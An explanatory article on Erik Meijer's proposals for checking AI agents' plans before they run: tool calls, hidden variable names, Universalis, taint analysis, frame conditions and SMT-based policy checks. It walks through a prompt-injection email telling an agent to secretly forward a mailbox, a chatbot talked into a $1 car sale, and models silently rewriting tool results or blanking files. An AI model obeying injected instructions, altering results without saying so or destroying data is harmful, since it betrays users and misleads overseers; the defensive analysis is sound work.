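# Erik Meijer on proving AI agents' actions safe before they run

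## Who is Erik Meijer, and why does he expect machines to write the code?

Erik Meijer is a Dutch computer scientist who designs programming languages. Most programmers know him for LINQ, which lets them write database queries inside an ordinary programming language, and for Reactive Extensions, a related tool for handling streams of events. Since leaving Meta in 2024, he has argued that machines will write most code. He does not trust those machines, so he also argues that no AI agent should act until separate software has proved that its plan is safe.

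In *Return of the Theorem*, a talk at the AI Summit in spring 2026, Meijer introduced himself as "the prophet of doom" and ended by calling himself an AI optimist. Both views draw on an idea he has worked with throughout his career, that a program can be data that other programs read, translate or reject.

### Agents, tool calls and proofs

On its own, a large language model can only take in text and give back text. If it writes "delete the file", the file stays where it is until somebody acts on the words.

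Tool calls change this. A developer gives the model a list of functions, such as one that sends an email, and the model can reply with a structured request that names a function and the values to use. Other software then runs the function and returns the result to the model. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal by making such calls in a loop, choosing each one based on what the last one returned.

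Meijer dates the real danger from June 2023, when OpenAI announced tool calls for GPT-4. In a talk transcribed in AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), he compared tool calls to handing the model a loaded gun. An agent can empty a bank account before it returns a polite answer, and checking that answer will not recover the money.

Agents are also easy to trick. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that the model will read, and the model obeys them. Meijer gives an example in *Guardians of the Agents*, his 2025 essay for the computing magazine ACM Queue. A user named Michelle asks an agent that can fetch and send mail to summarize her emails. One of the emails claims that, for legal compliance, the assistant must send a summary of the mailbox to an outside address and must not mention doing so. The agent complies, and by the time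 Michelle reads her summary, the attacker has a copy. The model received both her request and the attacker's email as text, and current models cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a stated specification. The proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas testing tries only some inputs, so it can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain.

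Specifications often take the form of a contract. The contract states what must hold before the program runs (the precondition) and what the program promises afterwards (the postcondition). For a function that withdraws an amount *a* from an account with balance *b*, leaving a new balance *b′*, a simple contract would be:

- precondition: 0 < *a* ≤ *b*
- postcondition: *b′* = *b* − *a*

Verifying the function means proving that whenever the precondition holds at the start, the postcondition holds at the end. The proof covers only what the contract mentions. A function that made the withdrawal correctly but also emailed the account number to a stranger would still satisfy this contract.

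### A query that other software can read

Meijer began in academic research, and worked on Haskell, a language built around mathematical functions, while he was an associate professor at Utrecht University. Haskell's type system separates functions that only calculate from those that also affect the outside world, for example by deleting a file. It marks the types of the second kind with IO, for input and output. Meijer still uses this distinction to explain agents. In the 2026 talk, according to AI Engineer's transcript, he described a chatbot as a function from a question to an answer, then added "IO" to the type to show what tool calls had changed.

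He moved to Microsoft in about 2000 and stayed until 2013. There he helped create LINQ (Language Integrated Query), which Microsoft released in 2007. A small example best shows the part of LINQ that matters for his later argument.

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in a database, and a programmer wants the orders worth more than 100 euros. In Microsoft's language C#, the condition is `o => o.Total > 100`, which tests whether an order *o* has a total above 100. The programmer can store that condition in either of two forms.

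```csharp
Func<Order, bool>             run  = o => o.Total > 100;
Expression<Func<Order, bool>> read = o => o.Total > 100;
```

The condition is the same in both lines, but the compiler treats it differently. It turns `run` into executable code. Other software can give that code an order and get back a yes or a no, but can't easily see what the code does. For `read`, the compiler builds a small tree that represents the condition without running it. The operation "greater than" is at the top, with "the total of *o*" on one branch and the number 100 on the other.

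Other software can now read the tree and process it as needed. LINQ's database component translates it into `WHERE Total > 100` in SQL, the standard language for database queries. The database then filters the orders itself and sends back only the matching ones.

Software that can translate such a tree can also reject it. For example, a company could block any query that mentions the salary column before it reaches the database. Meijer's safety proposal applies the same idea to agents. The agent submits its plan as a data structure, and a checker examines the plan before anything runs. According to AI Engineer's transcript, Meijer told his audience that anyone who knew LINQ would recognize "one of the tricks that I always use."

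Reactive Extensions, his other well-known project from those years, applies the same kind of query to events that arrive over time, such as mouse clicks or price changes. After Microsoft he founded a company, Applied Duality. AI Engineer's speaker profile, *Erik Meijer*, also lists work on Google's language Dart and Facebook's language Hack. He was at Facebook, now Meta, from 2015 to 2024.

### From learned code to disposable code

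Meijer first claimed that machine learning would change programming when chatbots barely worked. In June 2018 he gave the keynote *Machine Learning* (2018), subtitled "Alchemy for the Modern Computer Scientist", at PLDI, a leading conference on programming languages. It was about "Software 2.0", the practice of learning code from examples instead of writing it. To build a spam filter this way, a programmer collects emails that people have marked as spam or not spam and trains a neural network on them. The trained network replaces hand-written rules. Meijer gave the talk again in Berlin as *Machine Learning* (2019).

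In the abstract, Meijer wrote that computer scientists had failed to turn formal specifications into code reliably and to understand accurately how programs with side effects behave. But his 2026 proposal depends on doing both. The difference, by his account, is that language models have since become good at the tedious work of writing programs and proofs.

At Facebook he worked on bringing machine learning into programmers' everyday tools. An undated talk abstract on his speaker page, Sessionize's *Erik Meijer*, describes a plan to apply machine learning at every layer of the company's toolchain and to extend the Hack language with probabilistic programming. In a probabilistic language, a variable can hold a range of possible values with their likelihoods, instead of one value such as a delivery time of 30 minutes, and the program calculates with the whole range. Meijer described this as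 making uncertainty a "first-class citizen" of mainstream languages.

That work ended in November 2022, when Meta laid off the entire 50-person research group that Meijer led, called Probability. He stayed on in another part of the company. ChatGPT appeared the same month. Meijer told the reporter Sharon Goldman (2024), in *The 'Meta AI mafia' brain drain continues*, that he saw at once that much of what his team had found hard or impossible was now within reach. Goldman also reports that he concluded the problem of developer productivity was "essentially solved". So he turned to knowledge workers, who far outnumber developers.

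His talk *The Programmer's Apprentice Season 2* (2023) gives a more technical version of the same story. His team had spent more than five years building specialized models for tasks such as code search and bug fixing, with limited success. General models like GPT then made the custom designs obsolete. He now expected one general-purpose personal tool to replace the specialized ones.

He left Meta in March 2024. He explained on LinkedIn that a large company offered no advantage to someone who wanted to build on language models, as quoted in *Erik Meijer leaves Meta* by Data Center Dynamics. He told Goldman that training such a model costs billions, but he only needed to send requests to models that others had trained. He planned a startup with two products, an assistant called Automind and a scripting language called Universalis.

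His best-known prediction also dates from 2024, but it comes to us secondhand. Gene Kim and Steve Yegge quote it in *Vibe Coding*, their book about building software by telling an AI what to write. According to the programmer's blog pbrazeale (2026), the quote reads, "The days of writing code by hand are coming to an end." When Kim introduced Meijer's spring talk in 2026, he gave the line as "likely coming to an end". The prediction at least fit how Meijer himself worked. In an endorsement on the publisher's page, Simon & Schuster's *Vibe Coding* (2025), he wrote that he had been doing "full AI-assisted coding" for more than two years and had seen both its benefits and its problems.

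In October 2024, Meijer went further in a talk at the programming conference SPLASH, *From AI Software Engineers to AI Knowledge Workers*. He observed that many software engineers exist to write business software that makes other people more productive, and asked why not "cut out the middleman" and let those people automate their own work with AI. An accountant who wanted a monthly report would describe it and get a working program.

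Meijer is optimistic about machines writing code, but he worries about safety when nobody checks it. An engineer who writes a program usually reads it, and colleagues often review it. The accountant will neither read the code nor have it reviewed. Meijer concludes in the same abstract that if end users are going to run AI-generated code on their own, the designers of the language must build safety and correctness into the language.

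By 2026 Meijer was a research scholar at Leibniz Labs, which AI Engineer associates with his research into verifying agents' actions before they happen. His statements about code had become blunter. In the spring talk he said that code "is now free" and that many people had not yet realized they could throw it away and have a model generate it again. He called Python, the most popular language for AI work, "an artifact of the past" because its designers had built it for human comfort. On 30 June, in *In Code They Act, In Proof We Trust* (2026), he extended the point to all languages, arguing that "we should stop designing languages for humans" because machines generate the program, consume it and prove it safe.

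It is unclear how far he means this. In the spring talk he praised Universalis because it reads like English and lets people see what an agent intends to do. The two statements are compatible if people will still read programs but no longer write them. In June, however, he also said that ordinary users would not understand the notation in his slides, and that this did not matter.

Kim is the only source for the strongest version of the claim, that "coding is a solved problem". Kim says that Meijer defended it in a conversation between them by asking whether anyone really believed a language model could not write programs in a few common classes of running time, such as those whose running time grows in proportion to the input, and that he said these classes make up only a small part of all possible programs. As Kim reports it, the argument is weak, because running time is a poor guide to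 difficulty. A payroll system may do nothing slower than sorting a list and still be hard to get right, because tax law is complicated. Meijer may well have had a better argument than the one reported in a host's introduction.

### What the evidence supports

Meijer tends to conflate three claims that can be true or false separately. The first is that models replace programs, so a trained network does what code used to do. The second is that models write programs but don't replace them. The third, and most ambitious, is that programmers are no longer needed.

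His safety proposal works only if models write explicit programs. If models replaced programs instead, as the 2018 keynote suggested they might, a checker would have no plan to inspect, because a trained network is a mass of numbers with no readable steps.

The evidence supports him on that point. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI was writing most of the production code at Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory. But about 88% of code changes still required a human to steer or contribute, which is evidence that programmers are still needed. "Steer or contribute" could mean anything from typing one sentence of instructions to rewriting the change by hand, so the figure doesn't measure how much work people were still doing.

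In October, DeepMind reported no significant speed-up from AI, but in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is an executive's judgment, not a measurement, and it concerns the pace of research more than who is needed to do it. The article describes AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug new models, so scientists are still involved.

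A second piece of evidence is a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, September 2026). The size of the gap is uncertain because 180% is the top of a range. Still, if writing code had been the main bottleneck, releases should have risen roughly in step with it, so some other part of the work must be slow. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, points to review, because AI produces code faster than people can read it.

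Meijer could reply to the study that if code is disposable, much of it will never appear in a release. An accountant who generates a script, uses it once and deletes it has automated some work, but a count of releases would miss it. So the finding is evidence that professional software still needs people, but it provides little evidence about whether end users can do their own small jobs without professionals.

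The review bottleneck arguably helps his case for automatic checking. If people cannot read code as fast as models write it, either some code will go unread or something other than a person will have to check it. Meijer wants software to do the checking, but people must first specify the rules it checks against. He opened the spring talk by telling his audience that he had already taken away their code and would now make them write "formal methods", which he expected to annoy them. A car dealer who wants an agent to negotiate sales, for instance, must state the prices and the minimum sale price in precise logic.

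That takes less typing than programming used to, but much of the same skill. Someone has to decide exactly what the business wants and think of the cases a careless rule would miss. An accountant working without an engineer would have to do this alone or rely on rules somebody else had written. As with the withdrawal contract above, it is easy to write a rule that is correct in everything it mentions but leaves out what matters.

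## How does Meijer treat a language model as a computer?

In *Virtual Machinations* (2024), an essay for ACM Queue, Meijer first worked out what the explicit programs in his safety proposal might look like and what would run them. He argues that a language model is closer to the central part of a new kind of computer, which he calls a neural computer, than to the database of facts many people think it is.

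### From predicting tokens to running instructions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meijer writes its basic operation as a function:

next : token* → ℙ(token)

The asterisk means "a sequence of". Given a sequence of tokens, the function returns a probability for each token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" would get a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To produce a whole answer, software picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the function again. It repeats this until it picks a token that means "stop" or the answer reaches a length limit.

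Meijer then drops the probabilities and keeps only the set of possible outputs. This lets him describe tools in the same notation as models, since a tool such as a weather service also takes an input and may return different results at different times.

Meijer compares a language model's context, the text it reads before it answers, to a computer's working memory. Developers use the context for information that the model's weights, the numbers fixed during training, don't contain, such as today's weather or the conversation so far. They also use it for a company's private files, which shouldn't be in the weights because anyone who used the model might get them out. When a computer's working memory fills up, the operating system moves data to and from the disk, so programs seem to have more memory than the machine has. Programmers call this virtual memory. Its counterpart for a language model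 is retrieval, in which software searches a large store for passages related to the question and loads only those into the context.

In early 2024, the largest widely used models could take in 128,000 to 200,000 tokens, and Meijer equated 200,000 tokens with roughly 500 printed pages. Google and other developers have since offered contexts of a million tokens or more. Retrieval still matters, because a large company's files would not fit in a million tokens and long contexts cost money. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (2025) gives the example of an agent that copies the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from one program to another. The transcript passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens.

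A processor also has an instruction set, the fixed list of operations it can perform. In a neural computer, the tools serve as the instruction set. Meijer calls the software that runs them the reasoning engine. It stops the model at each tool call and adds the result to the model's text before letting the model continue. The model resembles a branch predictor, the circuit in a processor that guesses which instruction will come next so the processor can start it early.

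Meijer notes that this last comparison is limited, because a branch predictor guesses its way through an existing program, whereas the model makes up the program one instruction at a time. This difference matters for safety because when a branch predictor guesses wrong, the processor detects the error by running the actual program, discards the work and loses a tiny amount of time. With a model, there is no existing program to check a guess against, and the engine executes that guess. Meijer suggests that the engine should back up and try another call whenever one fails, but a bad call can succeed. If the model emails the wrong person, no error triggers a second attempt, and backing up would not unsend the email.

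### Hiding values from the model

Meijer's best example of an unreliable neural computer is a weather report. A user asks for the weather in Palo Alto, and the weather tool returns 10,000°F. Because that temperature is implausible, the model gives the user 100°F instead, without mentioning the change. Developers add tools to supply information the model lacks, so a model that rewrites the tool's results defeats the purpose.

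His remedy also comes from processors. An instruction such as `ADD r3, r1, r2` contains no numbers to add. It names two storage slots, called registers, and a third for the result. Meijer wants the model to work the same way, handling only names while the engine holds the values. He demonstrates with a question about the weather between Mountain View and Menlo Park:

1. The opening instructions list the available tools and tell the model to name a variable for each result.
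2. The model works out that the city is Palo Alto and writes `[WEATHER("Palo Alto", @weatherPaloAlto`.
3. The engine stops the model at the closing bracket, runs the tool and stores the result, "Sunny and 80°F", under that name. It adds only the bracket to the model's text.
4. The model starts its answer and, where the weather should go, writes `[@weatherPaloAlto`.
5. The engine stops it again, looks up the name and shows the user "Sunny and 80°F". Once more, the model gets only a closing bracket.
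6. The model makes no further calls, so the answer is complete.

Hiding a value from the model stops the model from changing it, but doesn't make the value correct. If the tool had returned 10,000°F, the user would have seen 10,000°F. That is arguably better than a believable 100°F, because the user can tell something is broken. But if the next step were to call a tool that sets the air conditioning, the engine would pass 10,000 straight to it.

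In recent experiments, models often relied too much on their tools. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models false tool results. The models repeated a plausible false search result in 68% of cases and a wrong arithmetic result in 35.5%, or 24.5% when the arithmetic was off by a factor of two or more. Some wrote the right answer in their reasoning and then gave the user the wrong one. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, found that four small models relied on their tools even more. When a false tool result contradicted a model's correct answer, the model kept its answer at most 17.1% of the time.

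The failure Meijer describes does occur, since in most of the arithmetic cases the models did not pass on the wrong number. But the tool was wrong in those cases, so the models were right to ignore it. A model that can see a result can also be told to check it. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) tested this on 31 mathematical problems. False tool results cut accuracy from 100% to 72.4%, and making the model reflect on each result brought it back to 100%. A model that sees only `@result` can't do this, so in Meijer's design something else has to catch the error, such as a rule that rejects any air temperature above 150°F.

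Preventing prompt injection is a better reason to hide values. If the model that summarized Michelle's mailbox had seen only the name `@emails`, it could not have obeyed an instruction hidden in one of the emails. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent on this principle and described it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). They credit an earlier design by the programmer Simon Willison, who proposed keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan.

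Their analysis shows that such an agent can read three emails and forward them to a colleague, because the steps are the same whatever the emails contain, but it can't "complete the tasks due today" from a to-do list, because it must read the list to know which tools to call. Meijer would use special tools to reveal values in "rare cases", but completing the tasks on a to-do list is an ordinary request. Even summarizing Michelle's mail requires some model to read it.

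Costa and colleagues give that job to a second model, which has no tools and can return its answer only in a fixed form, such as yes or no. With the safety rules switched off, this extra machinery lowered the agent's performance by only 6.3%, but practical attacks still got through. Hiding values helped the agent do more work within the rules, but it did not replace them.

### Names in ordinary function calls

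Meijer adapted the idea to AI companies' standard tool-calling interfaces in *From Function Frustrations to Framework Flexibility* (2025). The developer adds a `result` parameter to every function, and the model fills it with a name. To add 1 and 2, the model calls the calculator with the name `@Sum` and gets back only the text `@Sum`. Software on the user's side keeps the number 3 and inserts it when it displays the answer.

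The essay also describes models that avoid their tools. Meijer gave a model a calculator and asked for the sum of the numbers from 10 down to 0. It often answered 55 without using the calculator. Sometimes it sent the calculator an expression containing a literal "...", which is not valid arithmetic. In another example, the calculator returned 0 for 1+2, but the model reported 3.

Meijer's claim that variable names "directly" resolve these inconsistencies is too strong. A model given 1+2 can still answer 3, whatever the calculator's result is called. Names work when the value comes from outside, like a temperature or a bank balance, because the model cannot work it out.

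Names also make a conversation reusable. Meijer defines `mean(@X, @Y, @Mean)` as a sequence of two calls, one to add two numbers and one to halve the sum, which anyone can then run on any two numbers. He also suggests having a reasoning model write a plan in words and an ordinary model add the tool calls, because in spring 2025 many reasoning models were poor at breaking a solution into calls.

### Universalis and Automind

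A model's output is close to a program once it consists of tool calls and variable names. Meijer turned it into a language, Universalis, based on Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and rules about how things are related. *Unleashing the Power of End-User Programmable AI* (2025) presents Universalis and Automind, the system that runs it. Models write Universalis, but it is meant to be readable by non-programmers, so each piece of code sits in square brackets inside an English sentence.

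His first example is about Alice, who buys a kilo of apples for `@B` dollars and sells them for `@S`. What is her profit in percent? The core of the program, slightly shortened, is:

```
The profit is $[@D is (@S-@B)].
The profit percentage is [@P is (@D/@B)*100]%.
```

With `@B` = 10 and `@S` = 17, Automind computes a profit of 7 dollars, which is 70% of the purchase price. As in a spreadsheet, the reader can switch between the formulas and the numbers.

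A user can add a contract or let Automind generate one. The precondition `[@B>0]` rejects a purchase price of zero, which would make the program divide by zero. Meijer compares it to a validation rule in Excel, which shows an error when someone enters a forbidden value. A useful postcondition would check that raising the purchase price by `@P` percent gives the selling price. If the model had mistakenly divided the profit by the selling price, it would have got 41%. Raising the $10 purchase price by 41% gives $14.10, not the $17 selling price, so the check would fail.

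Automind checks preconditions before it runs the program and postconditions afterwards. This works for the apple example, because the check catches a wrong percentage before anyone acts on it. If the program had sent money, the error would appear only after the payment. The checks are also tests of a single run rather than proofs, although Meijer writes in the same essay that formal methods should enforce safety. He had mentioned a stronger option, proof-carrying code, in *Virtual Machinations*. It requires the model to produce a proof along with its program.

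Universalis is deliberately small because Meijer wants it simple enough for models to write and for theorem provers to analyze. For instance, it has no explicit loops, so a tool that converts one file to PDF automatically converts every file in a list. Behind the English, Automind stores each program as a list of comments and expressions that other software can process, much like the LINQ tree.

The essays contain designs and examples but no benchmark. Meijer doesn't report how often models write correct Universalis, or whether he tested his claim that anyone who can write basic Excel formulas can understand it. The examples are also careless. The published profit formula has an extra closing parenthesis. In the PDF example, the folder is `@dir` in the question, `@src` in the explanation and `@directory` in the code, so the printed code never receives the folder the user chose. A reader could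 easily miss that mistake, which is a problem for a language whose safety depends partly on people reading it.

### Code as a way to call tools

AI companies have adopted a related practice, in which the model writes a short program in a common programming language rather than Universalis. The program calls the tools and passes results between them. Researchers were already testing this in 2024. In September 2025, Varda and Pai's *Code Mode* described a version for the internet company Cloudflare in which models write TypeScript. Anthropic followed in November, and OpenAI introduced its own version with GPT-5.6 in July 2026.

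They mainly wanted to cut costs by no longer having to pass intermediate results through the model. The results can also stay hidden from the model, as Meijer wanted, but the protection is weaker. In Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the model writes the program and sees whatever it outputs at the end. Meijer's engine withholds every value unless a special tool reveals it.

The savings depend on the task. On a benchmark with 75 project-management tools, Anthropic measured about 38% fewer billed input tokens and no change in accuracy. On customer-service tasks that needed only one or two calls per turn, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%.

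Writing code can also make agents more accurate. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared it with ordinary tool calls on 14 models and found it as good or better for 11. The other three, all older GPT models, lost 20 to 27 percentage points because they wrote line breaks incorrectly and their programs crashed. The test provides little evidence about hidden values, because in the tasks that chained several calls, the models filled in intermediate results from their own knowledge, which Meijer wants to prevent.

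*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) comes closer to Meijer's design, because its programs passed real results from one simulated tool to the next. Rai fixed the analysis in advance and tested three open-weight models on 119 tasks each. Writing code cut token use by 70–90%. The success rate rose from 86% to 99% for one model and from 36% to 56% for another, with no clear change for the third.

Rai also found that two of the three models did this well only when they knew what form each tool's result would take, such as a list or a single record. Without that information, success fell from 89% to 66% for one and from 56% to 16% for the other. The strongest model hardly needed it. Weaker models that can't look at a value seem to need a description of it, so Meijer's design might have to provide one. Meijer noted in early 2025 that the standard format for describing tools had no place for the type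 of result. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* now has a place for it.

OpenAI advises developers to use direct calls instead of this method when each result needs fresh judgment. It also recommends direct calls by default for actions that change data or need approval, so that it stays clear what someone has authorized. Meijer most wants a complete program in advance for these same actions.

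## How would an agent's plan be checked before it runs?

In *Guardians of the Agents* (ACM Queue, July–August 2025), Meijer proposes that an agent write out its complete plan, called a workflow, before it acts. Separate software then checks the workflow against a set of written rules, called a policy, and runs it only if it passes. He first explains why he finds the usual safeguards insufficient.

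### Why the usual safeguards fall short

AI companies rely heavily on evaluations that test a model for harmful behavior before release. Like any tests, these can miss problems. Meijer adds that models are random, so a model that passes a test today may fail the same test tomorrow.

A developer can also make the agent ask for permission before every tool call. Meijer compares these pop-ups to cookie banners. Before long, people who want to finish a job stop reading them and click "Allow".

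Output filters, often called guardrails, block problematic text. They may also block harmless answers that contain a forbidden word, and people in different cultures disagree about which words to forbid. In his June 2026 talk, Meijer raised the more basic problem that nobody can prove an answer is safe, because "That's not a mathematical property" (AI Engineer's transcript). Whether a plan sends an email outside the company is a much more precise question, so he checks actions instead of answers.

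A runtime monitor watches each tool call as the agent works. The essay describes one built on a security automaton, a small set of states with rules for moving between them. The monitor starts in a "compliant" state and stays there while the agent reads mail or writes to colleagues. If the agent tries to email an outside address, the automaton moves to an error state and the monitor stops the agent.

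Meijer objects that by the time a monitor intervenes, the agent has already read private mail, so some damage is inevitable. This objection is weak in his mailbox example, because the user, Michelle, asked the agent to read her mail, and a monitor can stop the agent before it sends a copy to the attacker.

Monitors work less well on tasks that involve several irreversible actions. Suppose an agent closes a customer's account and then tries to transfer the balance to a bank that the policy forbids. A monitor would block the transfer, but the account would already be closed. A checker that read the whole plan first would detect the forbidden transfer and stop both steps. *Background And Related Work*, part of the documentation for clauz3, a tool that checks Python programs written by agents, makes the same argument for checking in advance.

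### Writing the plan before reading the mail

Databases once had a weakness similar to prompt injection. If a website pasted a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor could type a command that deleted a table. Programmers solved this by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text, and Meijer wants the same separation for agents.

When Michelle asks for a summary of her emails, the model writes a workflow. The essay prints it in JSON, a common data format, but it amounts to three steps:

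```
1. fetch_mail()                      -> emails_fetched
2. summarize_emails(emails_fetched)  -> email_summary
3. return email_summary
```

The model has not seen any email at this point. It uses the name `emails_fetched` for a value that doesn't exist yet, much as it used `@weatherPaloAlto` in the weather example. Other software then runs the steps in order. The plan is already complete when the attacker's email arrives in step 1, so the hidden instruction can't add a step that sends mail.

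The attacker can still influence the summary, because step 2 uses a language model that reads the emails. That model might leave something out or repeat a lie, but it can't call any tools. In Meijer's example, the model labels the attacker's email "SUSPICIOUS". He would use ordinary filters to protect this step.

Writing the plan early doesn't help if the model has already received a malicious instruction. A model reads a description of each tool before it plans, and whoever supplies the tool can hide an instruction there. A malicious user can also ask for the mail to go elsewhere. In both cases the model may write a plan that emails the summary to an outside address. Meijer therefore adds a verification step, which makes the sequence "generate, verify, then execute".

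For the mailbox, the verifier uses taint analysis, which traces whether data from a given source can reach a forbidden destination. The policy forbids data from the mail-fetching tool from reaching the body of an email to anyone outside valleysharks.com, Michelle's company. The checker works through the malicious plan as follows:

1. `emails_fetched` comes from the mailbox, so the checker marks it as tainted.
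2. The plan computes `email_summary` from `emails_fetched`, so the summary is tainted too.
3. The plan puts `email_summary` in the body of an email to an outside address, so the checker rejects the plan.

The checker does all this without fetching any mail. Meijer suggests existing tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep, which security teams use to find similar paths in ordinary code. His printed rule is only a sketch. It isn't valid JSON, and it labels the fetched mail `email_summary`, although the plan uses that name for the summary.

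A simpler rule that allowed email only to colleagues would also stop this attack, but it would prevent Michelle from inviting a client to lunch. The taint rule allows that invitation as long as its text doesn't come from her mailbox.

This check is easy because the outside address appears in the plan. If Michelle had asked the agent to forward a message to whoever wrote to her last, nobody would know the address until the agent had fetched the mail. The checker would have to reject the plan or leave the address for other software to check just before sending.

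Meijer concedes that some checks must happen at run time. His example is Java, which verifies a program before running it but still checks that a list is long enough each time the program looks up an item in it. This weakens his claim that checking in advance avoids any need to undo a half-finished plan, because a plan that passes the first check can still fail a later one after it has done something irreversible.

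### Deleting two files but not a third

Taint rules control where data goes. To show how a checker could catch other kinds of damage, Meijer uses a request to delete the files foo.txt and bar.txt. Suppose the folder also contains baz.txt.

The agent has a `delete_file` tool, which accepts a file name or a pattern. The pattern `*.txt` matches every file whose name ends in ".txt". A model might make one call, `delete_file("*.txt")`, because it is simpler than making two.

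A checker needs a contract for the tool and another for the user's task. If *F* is the set of files before the deletion and *F′* is the set afterwards, the obvious postconditions are:

- tool: for every file *f*, if *f* matches the pattern, then *f* ∉ *F′*
- task: foo.txt ∉ *F′* and bar.txt ∉ *F′*

Deleting `*.txt` satisfies both. It leaves the folder empty, so foo.txt and bar.txt are gone and the plan passes the check, even though it also deletes baz.txt.

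These contracts also have a flaw that Meijer doesn't mention: they make it impossible to prove that the sensible plan works. That plan deletes foo.txt and then bar.txt, but the tool's contract for the second call guarantees only that bar.txt will be gone. It doesn't rule out the second call restoring foo.txt.

Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, the part of a contract that covers what must stay unchanged. He connects it to the "frame problem", which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. For the delete tool, the condition is:

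- for every file *f*, if *f* does not match the pattern, then *f* ∈ *F′* exactly when *f* ∈ *F*

This fixes the sensible plan, because deleting bar.txt can no longer affect foo.txt. Meijer writes that the `*.txt` plan now "fails to verify", but that doesn't follow from the contracts he prints. The tool's frame condition protects only files that don't match the pattern, and baz.txt matches `*.txt`. The task's contract still doesn't mention baz.txt, so the bad plan passes.

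The task needs a frame condition of its own:

- for every file *f* other than foo.txt and bar.txt, *f* ∈ *F′* exactly when *f* ∈ *F*

Now the task requires baz.txt to survive, while the tool's contract guarantees that `*.txt` deletes it. The checker finds the contradiction and rejects the plan. Both frame conditions are necessary:

| Frame conditions | Delete `*.txt` | Delete foo.txt, then bar.txt |
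|---|---|---|
| None | Passes | No proof possible |
| Tool only | Passes | Passes |
| Task only | Fails | No proof possible |
| Tool and task | Fails | Passes |

Even the complete version covers only whether a file exists. A tool that erased the contents of baz.txt without deleting the file would still satisfy that version. Meijer had this kind of accident while preparing his June 2026 talk. He told the audience that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted one of his files, but according to AI Engineer's description of the slide, the agent had run a command that blanked it. To catch that, the frame condition would also have to require that the contents stay the same.

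clauz3 approaches the problem from the other direction. Its checker works out every effect that a program can have, such as each file it might write, and assumes that nothing else happens. A rule can then limit the whole list, for example to files in one folder. This removes the need for separate frame conditions, but only for the kinds of effect that the checker tracks.

### Selling a car for a dollar

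Meijer gave the talk *Return of the Theorem* on 9 April 2026, according to the Enterprise AI Summit schedule (2026). In it, he asked for proof that a program does what the user requested, that it does nothing else (which the task's frame condition is meant to ensure), and that it is safe to run.

Meijer's main example came from a real incident in which somebody persuaded a car dealer's chatbot to sell him a car for $1. In his version, a customer asks for a Chevy and gives a budget of $1. The agent has to write a small Universalis program that determines whether there is a deal, and is not allowed to answer yes or no itself. The program consists of Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "this is true if these other things are true".

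The dealer writes the policy in the same language. It lists the price of each model and forbids any sale below a minimum, the floor price. Meijer suggests thinking of both the program and the policy as tables. The program's table contains every deal it could make, with the customer, the model and the price. The policy's table contains every deal the dealer allows. The program is safe if each row in its table also appears in the policy's table:

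program's deals ⊆ allowed deals

He checks this with an SMT solver, which searches for a counterexample to a logical formula or shows that none exists. Here, a counterexample is a deal that the program would accept but the policy forbids.

Suppose the floor price is $30,000. If the agent's program accepts whatever the customer offers, the solver can find an offer of $1 as a counterexample, and the checker rejects the program. If the program accepts only offers of at least $30,000, a counterexample would have to be both at least $30,000 and below $30,000, which is impossible, so the program is safe for every possible offer. The solver only has to show that these two conditions contradict each other, although Meijer describes it as searching by "brute force" through millions of examples.

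The same method works for other policies. For user permissions, the solver looks for someone who can perform an action without permission. Meijer also applies it to an add-on for the agent OpenClaw that secretly recorded what people typed. The checker would look for a path from the keyboard to the web. It could find one only if it could read the add-on's code or if the add-on came with an accurate contract.

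When a program fails the check, the agent writes another one. Meijer wants agents' actions presumed unsafe until proven safe, because he thinks running an unsafe action does far more harm than blocking a safe one. He contrasts this with criminal courts, which presume people innocent because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go.

The dealer writes the floor price, but somebody also has to turn the customer's request into a specification. Meijer calls this step "auto-formalizing" and appears to expect AI to do it. For the deletion request, AI would then have to supply the frame condition that protects baz.txt.

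### Who finds the proof?

In the workflows shown in *Guardians of the Agents*, the model writes a plan, and tools such as CodeQL or the SMT solver Z3 must establish whether the plan is safe. Meijer promises that the agent will have to "generate formal proofs" before it may act, but these workflows contain no proofs.

*Return of the Theorem* contains both designs. Meijer first has an SMT solver do the proving. A few minutes later, he says that the model should write the proof, because proofs, like Sudoku solutions, are hard to find but easy to check. He then recommends his own language partly because "proving is automatic", which means the solver does the proving again.

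In his talk *In Code They Act, In Proof We Trust*, given at the AI Engineer World's Fair on 30 June 2026, Meijer has the model supply the proofs. He used Lean, a language for writing both programs and machine-checked proofs. In his first attempt, the agent returns a plan of type `IO Answer` and a proof that the plan is safe. This fails because Lean lets software run an `IO` value but not look inside it, so there is nothing to base a proof on.

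Meijer's solution is for the agent to return a data structure that describes the plan, as LINQ does with queries. He uses a free monad, which records each operation along with what should happen to its result. A proof can then go through the plan one operation at a time. According to AI Engineer's transcript, he said models can generate these proofs, but he reported no tests of how often they succeed.

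He also told the audience that he was "just stealing" the idea from academics who invented proof-carrying code in the 1990s. clauz3 traces it to work by George Necula and Peter Lee in 1996 and 1997. The supplier of a program sends a proof with it, and the recipient runs a small checker on the proof before running the program. The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier, because a false proof fails the check. The early work concerned memory errors and similar faults, whereas Meijer wants to stop agents from leaking data or spending money.

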